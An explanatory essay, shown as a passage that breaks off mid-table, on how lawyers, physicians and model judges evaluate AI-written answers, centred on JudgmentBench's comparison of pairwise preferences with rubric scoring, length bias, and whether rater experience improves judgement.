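GDPval's graders chose between pieces of work, so we can't tell from their votes whether they would have reached the same verdicts by scoring each piece against a rubric. JudgmentBench was designed to test this for legal work. Yang and colleagues from Stanford, Snorkel AI and Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released it in May 2026. It contains 1,530 pairwise comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores from the same pool of 51 lawyers working on the same 30 tasks.

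### Who judged what

JudgmentBench's 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a set of 100 tasks that Harvey's experts wrote, each with its own rubric. Sixteen of the 30 are about transactions and fourteen about litigation. One task is to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to write questions for prospective jurors. The rubrics vary a lot in length. The rubric for a research question about which form to file for a contested proxy statement has two criteria, while the one for an email explaining what a client may not do between signing a deal and closing it has 26. Yang and colleagues confirmed when they presented the work in June 2026 that the lawyers who applied the rubrics had no part in writing them.

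Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between the two methods. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw three answers, one from each of three intended quality levels, and chose the better answer in each pair. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored three such answers one at a time. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. A lawyer who skipped a task got another that used the same method, so nobody could avoid the slower rubric scoring by skipping.

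The lawyers completed 1,023 sets of three judgements, or about 20 each, so few can have finished all 30 tasks. On average, about 17 lawyers judged each task by each method.

### An order that neither method had defined

Legal writing has no correct answer against which to test whether comparisons or rubric scores are more accurate. Using lawyers' preferences as the standard would automatically favour comparisons, just as using rubric scores would favour rubrics. Yang and colleagues therefore needed a ranking independent of both methods, so they built one into the answers.

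Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer. Its prompt included a quality profile with six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the prompt varied |
| --- | --- |
| Analytical depth | How far the answer examines implications and second-order effects |
| Precision | How closely it engages with exact wording instead of paraphrasing |
| Completeness | How thoroughly it covers the relevant points |
| Reasoning clarity | How explicitly it sets out its logical steps |
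| Judgement | How firmly it takes positions where the material supports them |
| Nuance | How well it handles ambiguity, exceptions and competing readings |

The team set all six dimensions to "excellent" for one answer, "good" for another and "intermediate" for the third. They kept the rest of the prompt the same, including its detailed rules on headings and tables. They never asked for a bad answer or a legal mistake, so the lawyers were mostly choosing between competent answers of differing quality. Choosing between the lease letters is a different kind of problem, because one reply puts the deadline a month late.

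The team generated 50 versions of each answer at each level and gave each lawyer one at random, so that one unusually good or bad draft could not decide the result for a task.

To check that the levels really differed, the team asked a partner at a large law firm, who found the differences plausible. They also had GPT-5.4 compare answers in pairs, and it preferred "excellent" to "good" 69% of the time and "good" to "intermediate" 67% of the time. This second check slightly favours comparison over scoring, because GPT-5.4 judged the answers by comparing them. It confirms that pairwise comparison can detect the levels, but someone scoring with a good rubric might have sound reasons to rate the same answers alike.

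### What each method recovered

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

For the first measure, the team pooled all the judgements on each task. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and averaged the rubric scores, which gave two rankings of the three levels. They compared each ranking with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With three levels, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and random rankings average 0.

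Pooled comparisons ranked "good" above "intermediate" on 28 of the 30 tasks, "excellent" above "good" on 25, and "excellent" above "intermediate" on 29. All three levels were therefore in the intended order on at least 23 tasks. Averaged rubric scores put the same three pairs in the intended order on 18, 16 and 17 tasks, while random guessing would do so on about 15.

The second measure, the win rate, is the share of pairs in which the lawyer chose the answer from the higher level or, under the rubric, gave it the higher score. Tied scores count as half a win.

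Comparisons did better than rubric scores on both measures, and Yang and colleagues found this advantage in both transactional and litigation work and at every level of experience. Rubric scores did better on litigation (a correlation of 0.429) than on transactional work (−0.094).

Comparisons also took about 40% as long as scoring, at under two minutes each. That is quick for choosing between two legal documents, even though each answer appeared in two of the three pairs, so lawyers didn't always have to read it afresh. Some tasks came with supporting documents of over a hundred pages, which the instructions allowed lawyers to skim. Taking longer seems to have helped, as lawyers chose the intended answer 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations, against 64.9% in the faster half.

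### Why 67% becomes 0.908

Lawyers picked the intended answer 67% of the time, so they missed it on about one pair in three. The correlation of 0.908 comes from pooling those same votes, so it doesn't show how often a single judgement is right.

Suppose 17 lawyers vote on one pair, each is right with probability 0.67, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least nine of them are:

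P(majority right) = Σ C(17, k) × 0.67^k × 0.33^(17−k), for k from 9 to 17

Here C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose which k lawyers are right. The sum is 0.93. So 17 mediocre judges make one very good one, because their errors mostly cancel out. The same calculation for other group sizes looks like this:

| Independent votes per pair | Each right 67% of the time | Each right 54% of the time |
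| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 54% |
| 5 | 80% | 57% |
| 17 | 93% | 63% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 79% |

Pooling judgements in groups of 17 would widen a 13-point gap between single judgements to 30 points. The real results were close to this. Averaged over the three pairs of levels, pooled comparisons were right on 91% of tasks and pooled rubric scores on 57%.

The correlation then widens the gap again, because it runs from −1 to 1, while accuracy runs from 0 to 1. If each pair of levels is ordered correctly with probability a, the expected correlation is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 93% becomes 0.86, and 63% becomes 0.26.

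With enough voters, almost any advantage over a coin toss produces a correlation near 1. Yang and colleagues make this point with lawyers who are right only 51% of the time. Such lawyers would need to cast about ten thousand independent votes for the majority to be right 98% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 therefore applies to panels of 17 and would change with the size of the panel. It is the right figure for someone building a benchmark from many votes, but someone who plans to ask one lawyer which of two drafts to send should use the 67%.

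The same logic does not guarantee that more rubric scores would help. Averaging more scores brings each level's average closer to its long-run value under the rubric. If the rubric awards no points for depth and nuance, the levels' averages will converge on the same value, however many lawyers apply the rubric.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyers' mistakes are independent. If all 17 lawyers favour some irrelevant feature, pooling their judgements strengthens the influence of that preference too.

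### Why the rubrics missed the order

Yang and colleagues found that the lawyers' scores were spread widely over the available range, so the result can't be explained by nearly every answer scoring close to full marks and leaving no room for differences.

The team also compared the marks that answers from different levels received on each criterion that awards points. In about three quarters of these comparisons, the two answers received the same marks. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the excellent one got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. A subtle analysis and a plain one earn the same point on a criterion such as "states the notice deadline", as long as both contain the date.

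Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of them matched one of the six dimensions. But most of those 67 concerned completeness, so an answer with better judgement or more nuance had few criteria on which to earn extra points.

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the result, and acknowledge that their design can't fully separate them. People may find it easier to tell two things apart than to score one, or legal quality may include things that experienced lawyers recognise but can't list in advance. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge images, gives some support to the second explanation. The experts judged images both in pairs and one at a time, and their pairwise judgements did better on all four overall measures. The advantage was largest for overall quality and conception and smallest for colour, which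 fits the idea that comparison helps most where criteria are vague.

In school research, by contrast, Benton and Gallacher turned examiners' marks into artificial comparisons and found that these predicted pupils' other results about as well as real comparisons did. The win rate in JudgmentBench treats rubric scores in much the same way, based on which of two answers scored higher, but here the scores did clearly worse than real comparisons. Pooling can't explain why the scores did worse, since each task had about 17 lawyers under both methods. But Benton and Gallacher checked the judgements against other exams the pupils had taken, while JudgmentBench checks them against the instructions in a prompt.

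Sebastian Nagl, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, makes a related criticism in *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers. He points out that the prompts changed all six dimensions together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, which rubrics are designed to detect. Nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers either. Nagl lists a reliability of 0.44 for the lawyers' rubric scores, which he describes as moderate. If lawyers scoring the same answer agree to that extent, their scores probably measure something real about it, though not the level that the prompt asked for.

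Yang and colleagues dealt with the complaint that all the dimensions rose and fell together by generating answers with mixed profiles, excellent on some dimensions and intermediate on others. They had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. The win rate was 58% for comparisons and 45% for rubric scores, so a gap of 13 points remained. However, the profiles still differed in their average level, the differences still came from a prompt, and the judge was a model.

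### The longer answer

Models write longer answers when a prompt asks for more depth, completeness and nuance. In 99.3% of JudgmentBench's pairs, the longer answer was the one intended to be better.

This makes the lawyers' result hard to interpret. They chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. Since that answer was almost always the longer one, they also chose the longer answer about 67% of the time, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell whether they were responding to quality or length. If the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers saw, it was shorter in only about 11 of their 1,530 comparisons. A program that always picked the longer answer would recover the intended order far better than any lawyer did.

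Yang and colleagues also tried to predict preferences from surface features alone: word count, sentence and word length, readability, and the number of headings and list items. Their predictions of the lawyers' preferences had an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Surface features therefore predict the votes to some extent, though this may be partly because they correlate with quality.

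To separate the effect of quality from that of length, the team generated new answers to a word-count target, making the excellent answers shorter than the weaker ones. In 300 matched comparisons, the excellent answer won 70.3% of the time at the original lengths. With the lengths reversed, it won 43.7% of the time, less often than it lost.

A simple way to separate the effects of quality and length is to assume that quality adds Q points to the excellent answer's win rate and length adds L points to the longer answer's win rate.

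- Excellent answer longer: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- Excellent answer shorter: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Adding the two equations gives Q = 7.0, and subtracting them gives L = 13.3. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answer's win rate exceeds 50%. If both answers were the same length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time.

The division is called symmetric because it assumes that extra length helps a weak answer as much as it helps an excellent one. It also assumes that the effects of length and quality add up. This second assumption makes little difference to the result. Repeating the calculation with log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model, attributes 65% of the effect to length and again gives an equal-length win rate near 57%.

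A more serious problem is that generating and selecting answers to fit a word count may alter more than their length, as Yang and colleagues warn. A model that has to cut an excellent memo by a third may drop an exception that the client needed. Readers who then prefer the longer document are right to do so, since completeness was one of the six dimensions. The 13.3 points therefore combine bias towards long documents with legitimate credit for the extra content, in unknown proportions.

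Even so, the experiment considerably weakens the main result. If 17 independent judges are each right 57% of the time, their majority is right in about 72% of cases instead of 93%, and the expected correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.44. If the lawyers' votes divide between length and quality in roughly this way, much of the 0.908 comes from length.

It also suggests that rubrics may have missed the intended order partly because extra words affect rubric scores less than they affect comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in four open-weight model judges. The researchers rewrote answers that a judge had rejected, making them wordier, more assertive or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate them again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately.

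Some of that robustness may be insensitivity. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges two answers that followed the instructions equally well, separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases. Scores that rarely change will be little affected by flattery, but they will also fail to reflect small improvements.

### How far the lawyers agreed

Measuring agreement normally means showing two people the same pair of answers. This almost never happened in JudgmentBench, because each answer had 50 versions. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task had a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing the same two documents. With 17 lawyers for each of 90 combinations of task and pair of levels, about five matches would be expected across the study. Yang and colleagues found three, far too few to measure agreement.

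They report two substitutes, both of which ask whether lawyers who saw different documents favoured the same quality level.

- Two lawyers chosen at random favoured the same level 55.3% of the time.
- A lawyer's verdict matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time (95% interval 61.8% to 70.7%).

The second figure is much higher mostly because the majority choice of about sixteen lawyers varies less than the choice of one colleague. If every lawyer independently picks the higher level 67% of the time, two lawyers will agree in 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of cases, and one lawyer will agree with the majority of the rest in about 64%.

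The observed 55.3% is almost exactly what this simple model predicts. The lawyers tended to prefer the higher-level answer, but their votes show no sign of agreement beyond that, as there would be if nearly everyone saw the difference on some tasks and nobody did on others.

Two lawyers reading the same two memos might agree much more than 55% of the time, because some "good" drafts are surely better than some "excellent" ones and careful readers could both notice that, but they might not. The 55% can't be compared with GDPval's 70.8%, which comes from graders who saw identical work and could choose a tie. Showing every lawyer the same few versions of each answer would have shown how often they agree about the same work, but the results would then have depended on those particular drafts.

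### The model judges

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight models, and all of them recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. The table shows the win rates of the lawyers and five of the models.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
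| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 picked the answer that the prompt had labelled as better more often than the lawyers did, but this doesn't show that it judges legal work better than they do. Choosing by word count alone would have matched the labels more often still. A Claude model also wrote all the answers, so the two Claude judges may be good at recognising what a related model writes when asked for excellent work, although Gemini's 82% shows that a judge can do well without being a Claude model.

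Four of these five models fell below 50% on rubric scores, meaning they tended to score the better answer lower. GPT-5.4 did so because, from "intermediate" to "excellent" answers, its deductions grew more than the points it awarded. On average, it awarded 9.4 points to "intermediate" answers, 9.9 to "good" and 10.3 to "excellent", but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Longer answers probably contain more statements for a judge to penalise. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores made little difference, raising that figure from 57% to 63%.

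The team also measured, for each task, how closely the models' rankings matched the lawyers'. For GPT-5.4, the average correlation was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubric scores. The smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4-mini did better on both, with 0.611 and 0.242. Its preferences were also the easiest to predict from surface features, with an AUC of 0.75, against 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The small model may therefore agree with lawyers partly because both favour long, well-organised documents.

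Other work on model judges supports using comparisons to rank systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgements and found that one model judge comparing answers in pairs could rank systems with a reliability of up to 0.986. When a single judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, adding more questions could not raise its reliability above a certain limit. For a panel of six current models, that limit lay between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the set of questions. But in the pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is a reason to show each pair in both orders.

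### The case for keeping rubrics

Yang and colleagues recommend comparisons as the default for evaluating legal work, and rubrics where someone needs to know why an answer is good or bad. A firm could see from the separate marks, for example, that a model keeps missing filing deadlines. *RubriX* (2026), which tests models built for rubric scoring, uses 17,365 pass-or-fail marks and 2,782 error counts from JudgmentBench's lawyers. That is about 13 marks for every answer scored, so the extra 2.8 minutes seem less wasteful.

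Nagl goes further and argues that rubrics should remain the default wherever results have to be justified. German examination law, for example, entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and saying that another answer was better doesn't provide them. He thinks comparison suits leaderboards better than exams.

When they presented the study, Yang and colleagues advised law firms choosing between AI products to collect their own lawyers' preferences instead of scoring the products against a playbook. Given the length experiment, a firm that follows this advice should at least check whether the preferred product is simply the one with the longest answers.

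The two methods could also be combined, either by having lawyers compare two answers with a rubric in front of them or by deriving rubrics from comparisons that lawyers have already made. One result is discouraging for the first idea, although it comes from a model. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law exams. When it used the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, and by Nagl's account it did no better when it compared scripts in pairs using the rubric. Using the professor's grades as the standard may have favoured rubrics, since a professor who has written a rubric presumably grades with it. The standard used in JudgmentBench may similarly have favoured comparisons.

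## Whether more years of experience make a better judge

Researchers often cite their raters' years of practice as a reason to trust the results. GDPval's graders, for example, needed at least four years in their occupation. JudgmentBench offers a way to test whether longer practice makes a better judge, because each of its comparisons has an intended winner and its lawyers reported from 3 to 35 years of practice. Those who had practised longest chose the intended winner least often.

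### The lawyers' results by years of practice

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Tasks per lawyer | Comparisons (estimate) | Intended answer chosen | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 11 | 50 | 74.6% | 0.571 |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 15 | 320 | 74.3% | 0.737 |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 24 | 540 | 67.5% | 0.728 |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 22 | 230 | 68.6% | 0.549 |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 30 | 130 | 63.7% | 0.388 |
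| 20 or more | 7 | 23 | 240 | 55.7% | 0.224 |

Two lawyers did not report their years of experience. Yang and colleagues give one total for the tasks completed under both methods, so the numbers of comparisons are estimates based on the assumption that half the tasks were comparison tasks, with three comparisons each.

Rubric scores declined much less, matching the intended order 55.5% of the time for lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience and 50.6% for those with 20 or more. The advantage of comparing over scoring therefore shrank from 19 points to 5. This counts against the explanation that comparison did so well in JudgmentBench because it lets lawyers use knowledge of quality that they can't write down in advance. Lawyers with decades of practice presumably have the most such knowledge, so comparison should have helped them most.

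### Why the win rate is the fairer measure

The decline in the last column of the table looks so steep partly because the groups differ in size. The rank correlation comes from pooled votes, so a group with more votes gets a higher correlation even if its members judge no better. If lawyers are right 70% of the time, one vote on each pair gives an expected correlation of 0.40, while the majority of five votes gives 0.67.

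The lawyers with 8 to 11 years of experience cast about six votes on each pair of quality levels. The three least experienced lawyers judged only about 16 comparison tasks between them, so most of their rankings must come from a single lawyer. Their correlation is therefore lower (0.571 compared with 0.728), even though they chose the intended answer more often.

The win rate averages individual verdicts without pooling them first. Adding lawyers makes it more precise but doesn't bias it, so it allows a fair comparison of groups of different sizes. It is still imprecise for small groups, and it can depend on which of the 30 tasks a group judged.

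### How much of the decline could be chance

Yang and colleagues do not give a margin of error for each group, but we can estimate one from their overall result. If all 1,530 comparisons were independent, the overall rate of 66.9% would have a margin of about 2.4 points either way. Their interval, which accounts for each lawyer casting many votes, runs from 62.2% to 71.5%, about twice as wide.

The gap between the lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience and those with 20 or more is 18.6 points. Treating their votes as independent gives a margin of about 8 points. If that margin is doubled, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 points. Even this range makes the gap look more certain than it is, because it was chosen for its size after the results were known, from the many possible comparisons among six groups.

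One unusual lawyer could not have produced the whole gap. When Yang and colleagues removed each lawyer in turn, the overall rate never rose above 67.5%. That is a rise of at most 0.6 points across 1,530 comparisons, so no lawyer fell more than about ten verdicts short of the average. Removing the worst-performing lawyer from the most senior group would therefore raise its rate from 56% to about 60% at most. Still, the seven lawyers in that group are a small sample of those with more than twenty years' practice, and several of them may have something in common besides long experience.

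### Possible reasons for the decline

Eleven of the lawyers were volunteers from large firms who received no extra pay, while Snorkel AI typically paid the other forty $100 to $150 an hour. The published tables break the lawyers down by years of experience and by employer separately, so they don't show whether the senior lawyers came mostly from one group. If so, the decline might reflect a difference between volunteers and paid annotators.

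The three lawyers with 16 to 19 years of experience also completed more tasks, nearly all 30, while those with 4 to 7 years averaged 15. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, so the less experienced ones may have judged tasks they knew better. But lawyers skipped even the least popular task only 22% of the time, so most of those who did few tasks probably stopped early. Since the tasks came in random order, stopping early wouldn't have given anyone an easier set, though it may have left them less tired.

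The senior lawyers may have paid less attention. Slower evaluations matched the intended order more often than faster ones, but only by about 6 percentage points. For inattention to explain the whole gap, the most senior lawyers would have had to guess at random on three quarters of the comparisons and judge the rest as well as the lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience. Unpaid or bored raters might guess that often, but three quarters is a large share.

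Another possibility is that length swayed the senior lawyers less. The intended winner was almost always the longer answer, so the table also shows roughly how often each group chose the longer one, which was 74% of the time for lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience and 56% for those with 20 or more. In the length experiment, being longer added about 13 points to an answer's win rate (95% interval about 6 to 20). With an effect of 13 points, the most senior lawyers would have chosen the intended answer about 63% of the time even if they couldn't tell the quality levels apart, which is more often than they did. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the comparison makes it plausible that these lawyers gave length less weight.

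They may also have had a different idea of good work. The prompt for an "excellent" answer asked for more implications, exceptions and competing readings. A partner who has spent decades shortening other people's memos may prefer the plainer version, and may be right about what the client needs. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes quality in legal work as contested, and says experts can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. On this view, choosing against the intended order isn't necessarily a mistake. But the lawyer who vetted the quality levels had over 30 years of experience and found the differences realistic.

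### Data that would separate the explanations

Yang and colleagues already have some of the data needed. Comparing senior and junior lawyers within the Snorkel group would remove the difference in recruitment, and comparing lawyers who spent similar amounts of time would partly control for differences in attention. Plotting each lawyer's win rate against exact years of practice would show whether the decline is gradual or comes from a few people.

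To tell inattention from resistance to length, we need pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Only twelve lawyers returned for the length experiment, too few to group by years of experience, but we can use its results to predict what a larger version would find. Suppose quality adds 7 points to the better answer's win rate, as in that experiment, and length accounts for the rest of each group's advantage.

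| How the lawyers judge | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like those with 4 to 7 years | 74% | 40% |
| The same, but with three quarters of votes at random | 56% | 48% |
| With almost no weight on length | 56% | 58% |

The second and third rows match on ordinary pairs, so JudgmentBench's main data can't distinguish them. They differ by ten points on reversed pairs. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 independent comparisons, or nearly 800 if each lawyer's votes are as closely related as they were in JudgmentBench. The larger number would require about 25 senior lawyers judging 30 pairs each.

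To show whether the senior lawyers judge well, a study would need pairs of answers that differ only in a planted legal error. Reversed pairs wouldn't be enough. If senior lawyers caught more of the planted errors while choosing fewer long answers, their low score in JudgmentBench would look like a sign of better judgement.

### A survey of 52 physicians

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) also divided their raters by experience. They took patients' questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors with verified credentials answer the public. For each question, they collected a doctor's reply from the forum and generated one answer with GPT-4 and another with Meta AI, both now long outdated. Between March and May 2025, each of 52 physicians ranked the three unlabelled answers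 to each of three questions from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

The physicians gave GPT-4 an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the human doctors 2.53. With three answers and no ties, an average rank converts directly into a win rate:

win rate = (3 − average rank) / 2

GPT-4 therefore won about 69% of its comparisons, Meta AI 59% and the doctors 24%.

The 28 physicians with less than five years in practice gave GPT-4 an average rank of 1.58 (a win rate of 71%), the six with 10 to 15 years gave it 1.56 (72%), and the nine with more than 15 years gave it 1.75 (63%). Every group ranked the human doctors last on average, and the most experienced raters gave them an average rank of 2.62 (a win rate of 19%).

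The abstract describes the physicians with less than five years of experience as the most favourable to GPT-4, although the group with 10 to 15 years ranked it slightly higher. It is also unclear which model the most experienced group preferred. The published version describes GPT-4 as ahead at every level of experience. But the three average ranks must add up to six, so if the most experienced group gave GPT-4 1.75 and the doctors 2.62, it must have given Meta AI 1.63, which is a better rank than GPT-4's. This is consistent with an earlier version of the paper, *Physician Evaluations of Large Language Model-Generated Responses to Medical Questions by Region*, which reports GPT-4 as the favourite among those with less than 15 years.

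These differences are too small to be reliable with a sample this size. Nine physicians ranking answers to three questions each produce 27 rankings, so an average rank has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.26. The gap between the least and most experienced physicians was only 0.17. Brooks and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the results as exploratory. The questions came from a bank of 20 or 30 (the paper gives both numbers), so the small groups also ranked answers to largely different questions.

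The recruitment creates further problems. Invitations went out through professional networks, and recipients could pass them on to colleagues. Recipients were told that the study compared doctors with AI, so physicians with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Nearly four fifths of the raters were men, and over half were aged between 25 and 34. Raters could also probably recognise the model answers easily, because the doctors' forum posts were often less structured and more conversational.

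Unlike JudgmentBench, the survey had no intended order or other standard of correctness, so it could show that senior physicians prefer different answers but not whether they judge better or worse.

### Choosing a winner and finding its mistakes

Experience may matter more for finding errors than for choosing the better answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience judged two answers to each of 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. One answer came from the centre's physicians and the other from the 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

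The three raters agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943). They agreed much less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.486), and the most experienced rater reported the most errors. The physicians' answers were so much better that a beginner could tell, so experience could make little difference. If both answers were good, an error that only a specialist notices might decide the comparison.

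The difference between the raters may not be due to years of experience. The doctor with 23 years was a specialist in clinical pharmacology, while the other two were internal medicine residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. With only one person at each level, differences in how strict each person was could also explain the result. All three were authors of the paper.

*Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant difference in overall ratings between junior and senior radiology residents. But the juniors rated one of the two models, ChatGPT-o1, higher than the seniors did. The seniors may have known more of the typical diagnostic mistakes, or the juniors may have been more comfortable with AI.

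### Older research on experience and judgement

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made judgements about mental health and other psychological matters, such as diagnoses and likely outcomes. More experienced clinicians were slightly more accurate, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time.

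Most of these studies compared clinicians who all had some training, so the small difference shows how little extra experience adds, not whether training helps. Lay raters might do much worse. The result also combines education with clinical practice, while most studies of language models report only years of practice.

Doctors with more experience may even perform worse. In *Systematic review* (2005), Choudhry and colleagues collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice.

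| Finding | Evaluations |
| --- | --- |
| Performance fell with experience on every outcome | 32 |
| It fell on some outcomes and showed no relationship on others | 13 |
| It rose at first and then fell | 2 |
| No relationship | 13 |
| It rose on some outcomes and showed no relationship on others | 1 |
| It rose on every outcome | 1 |

This count of results does not show how large the declines were. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, the original studies used too many different measures for a standard meta-analysis. Many of the measures also tested whether doctors followed current recommendations, which favours those who trained recently.

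The effect of years in practice is also hard to interpret because several influences change together. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on doctors' skills, lists ageing, time since training, outdated knowledge, a growing number of cases seen and increasing specialisation. A doctor with 25 years' experience may recognise a rare disease because an earlier patient had it, but may also recommend a treatment that guidelines have dropped. Whether this doctor judges a model's answer better than a recent graduate would depends on the question.

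These studies measured clinical work, whereas raters judge text that someone else has written. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, a secondary analysis of a randomised trial, comes closer to that task. It looked at how well physicians judged summaries of research, some of which exaggerated their findings. Older physicians did worse. Physicians who had led research were better at recognising the exaggerated summaries, but tended to be too critical of the sound ones. A test of raters should therefore include good answers as well as flawed ones, because a test with only flawed answers would give full marks to a rater who objects to everything.

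### When practice leads to skill

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop skilled intuition only if the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and they have the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

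Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick stocks don't meet the first condition, because the market price already reflects any reliable public clue. People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and tested his predictions by feeling their tongues. He never washed his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, and every new case made him more confident in his judgement.

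Much legal drafting seems to offer poor feedback. A client may not rely on an indemnity clause for ten years, if ever. If a partner shortens a junior lawyer's memo and the client is satisfied, nobody learns whether the longer version would have been better. A partner can do this for decades and develop strong preferences without finding out whether they are right. A lawyer who files the wrong form finds out much sooner, because the court or regulator rejects it.

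Experience should therefore help lawyers more with some judgements than with others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, senior lawyers may be very good at catching a wrong filing form or deadline but no better than their juniors at ranking two memos by depth and nuance. JudgmentBench tested the second kind of judgement, because none of its prompts called for a legal error.

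Asking raters how sure they are would not solve the problem. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because people can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one.

### What to report besides years

A study should report how well its raters judge. Researchers can plant errors in some answers to see whether raters catch them, and show some pairs twice to see whether a rater's verdict changes. If they also published each rater's anonymous results with their years of practice, readers could check whether experience made any difference in that study.

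The raters' recent work also matters. A useful description would include how many hours a week they practise, how much of that time they spend on the kind of task they are judging, whether they regularly review other people's work, and how they usually find out about their mistakes. A lawyer who handles the disputes over leases they drafted gets better feedback than one who never sees the leases again.

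Raters with strong credentials can still disagree. *CDTD-Agent* (2026), a pilot study of AI advice for a single diabetes case, used thirty senior clinicians as raters. Of these, 25 had doctorates, 28 worked at hospitals in China's top grade and 28 had more than ten years of experience. Yet agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across the eight criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. They agreed most on whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate. A single agreement figure for the whole panel would have hidden these differences, so researchers should report agreement for each criterion.

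Studies should also report how experience relates to the raters' other characteristics, such as employer, specialty, pay and familiarity with AI. Brooks and colleagues suggest that early-career physicians may have ranked the models slightly higher because they were more used to digital technology. They asked the physicians how much they relied on AI in their practice (the average was 19%) but published no breakdown by preference. Comparing heavy and light AI users with similar years of practice would have tested that explanation directly, though 52 physicians would probably have been too few to settle it.

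## Law professors choosing between colleagues' answers and model answers

JudgmentBench's lawyers compared model answers only with other model answers, so their votes don't show how models compare with lawyers. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked contract law professors to choose between answers by fellow professors and answers by models. The professors chose the model's answer about three times in four.

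### How the professors wrote and judged the answers

Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools took part. All of them teach from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Each submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the Stanford research team selected 40 of these, ten of each of four types.

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Case or code | Why did the court treat a shop's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? |
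| Doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? |
| Hypothetical | I promise $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz and revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Can the winner claim the prize? |
| Policy | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? |

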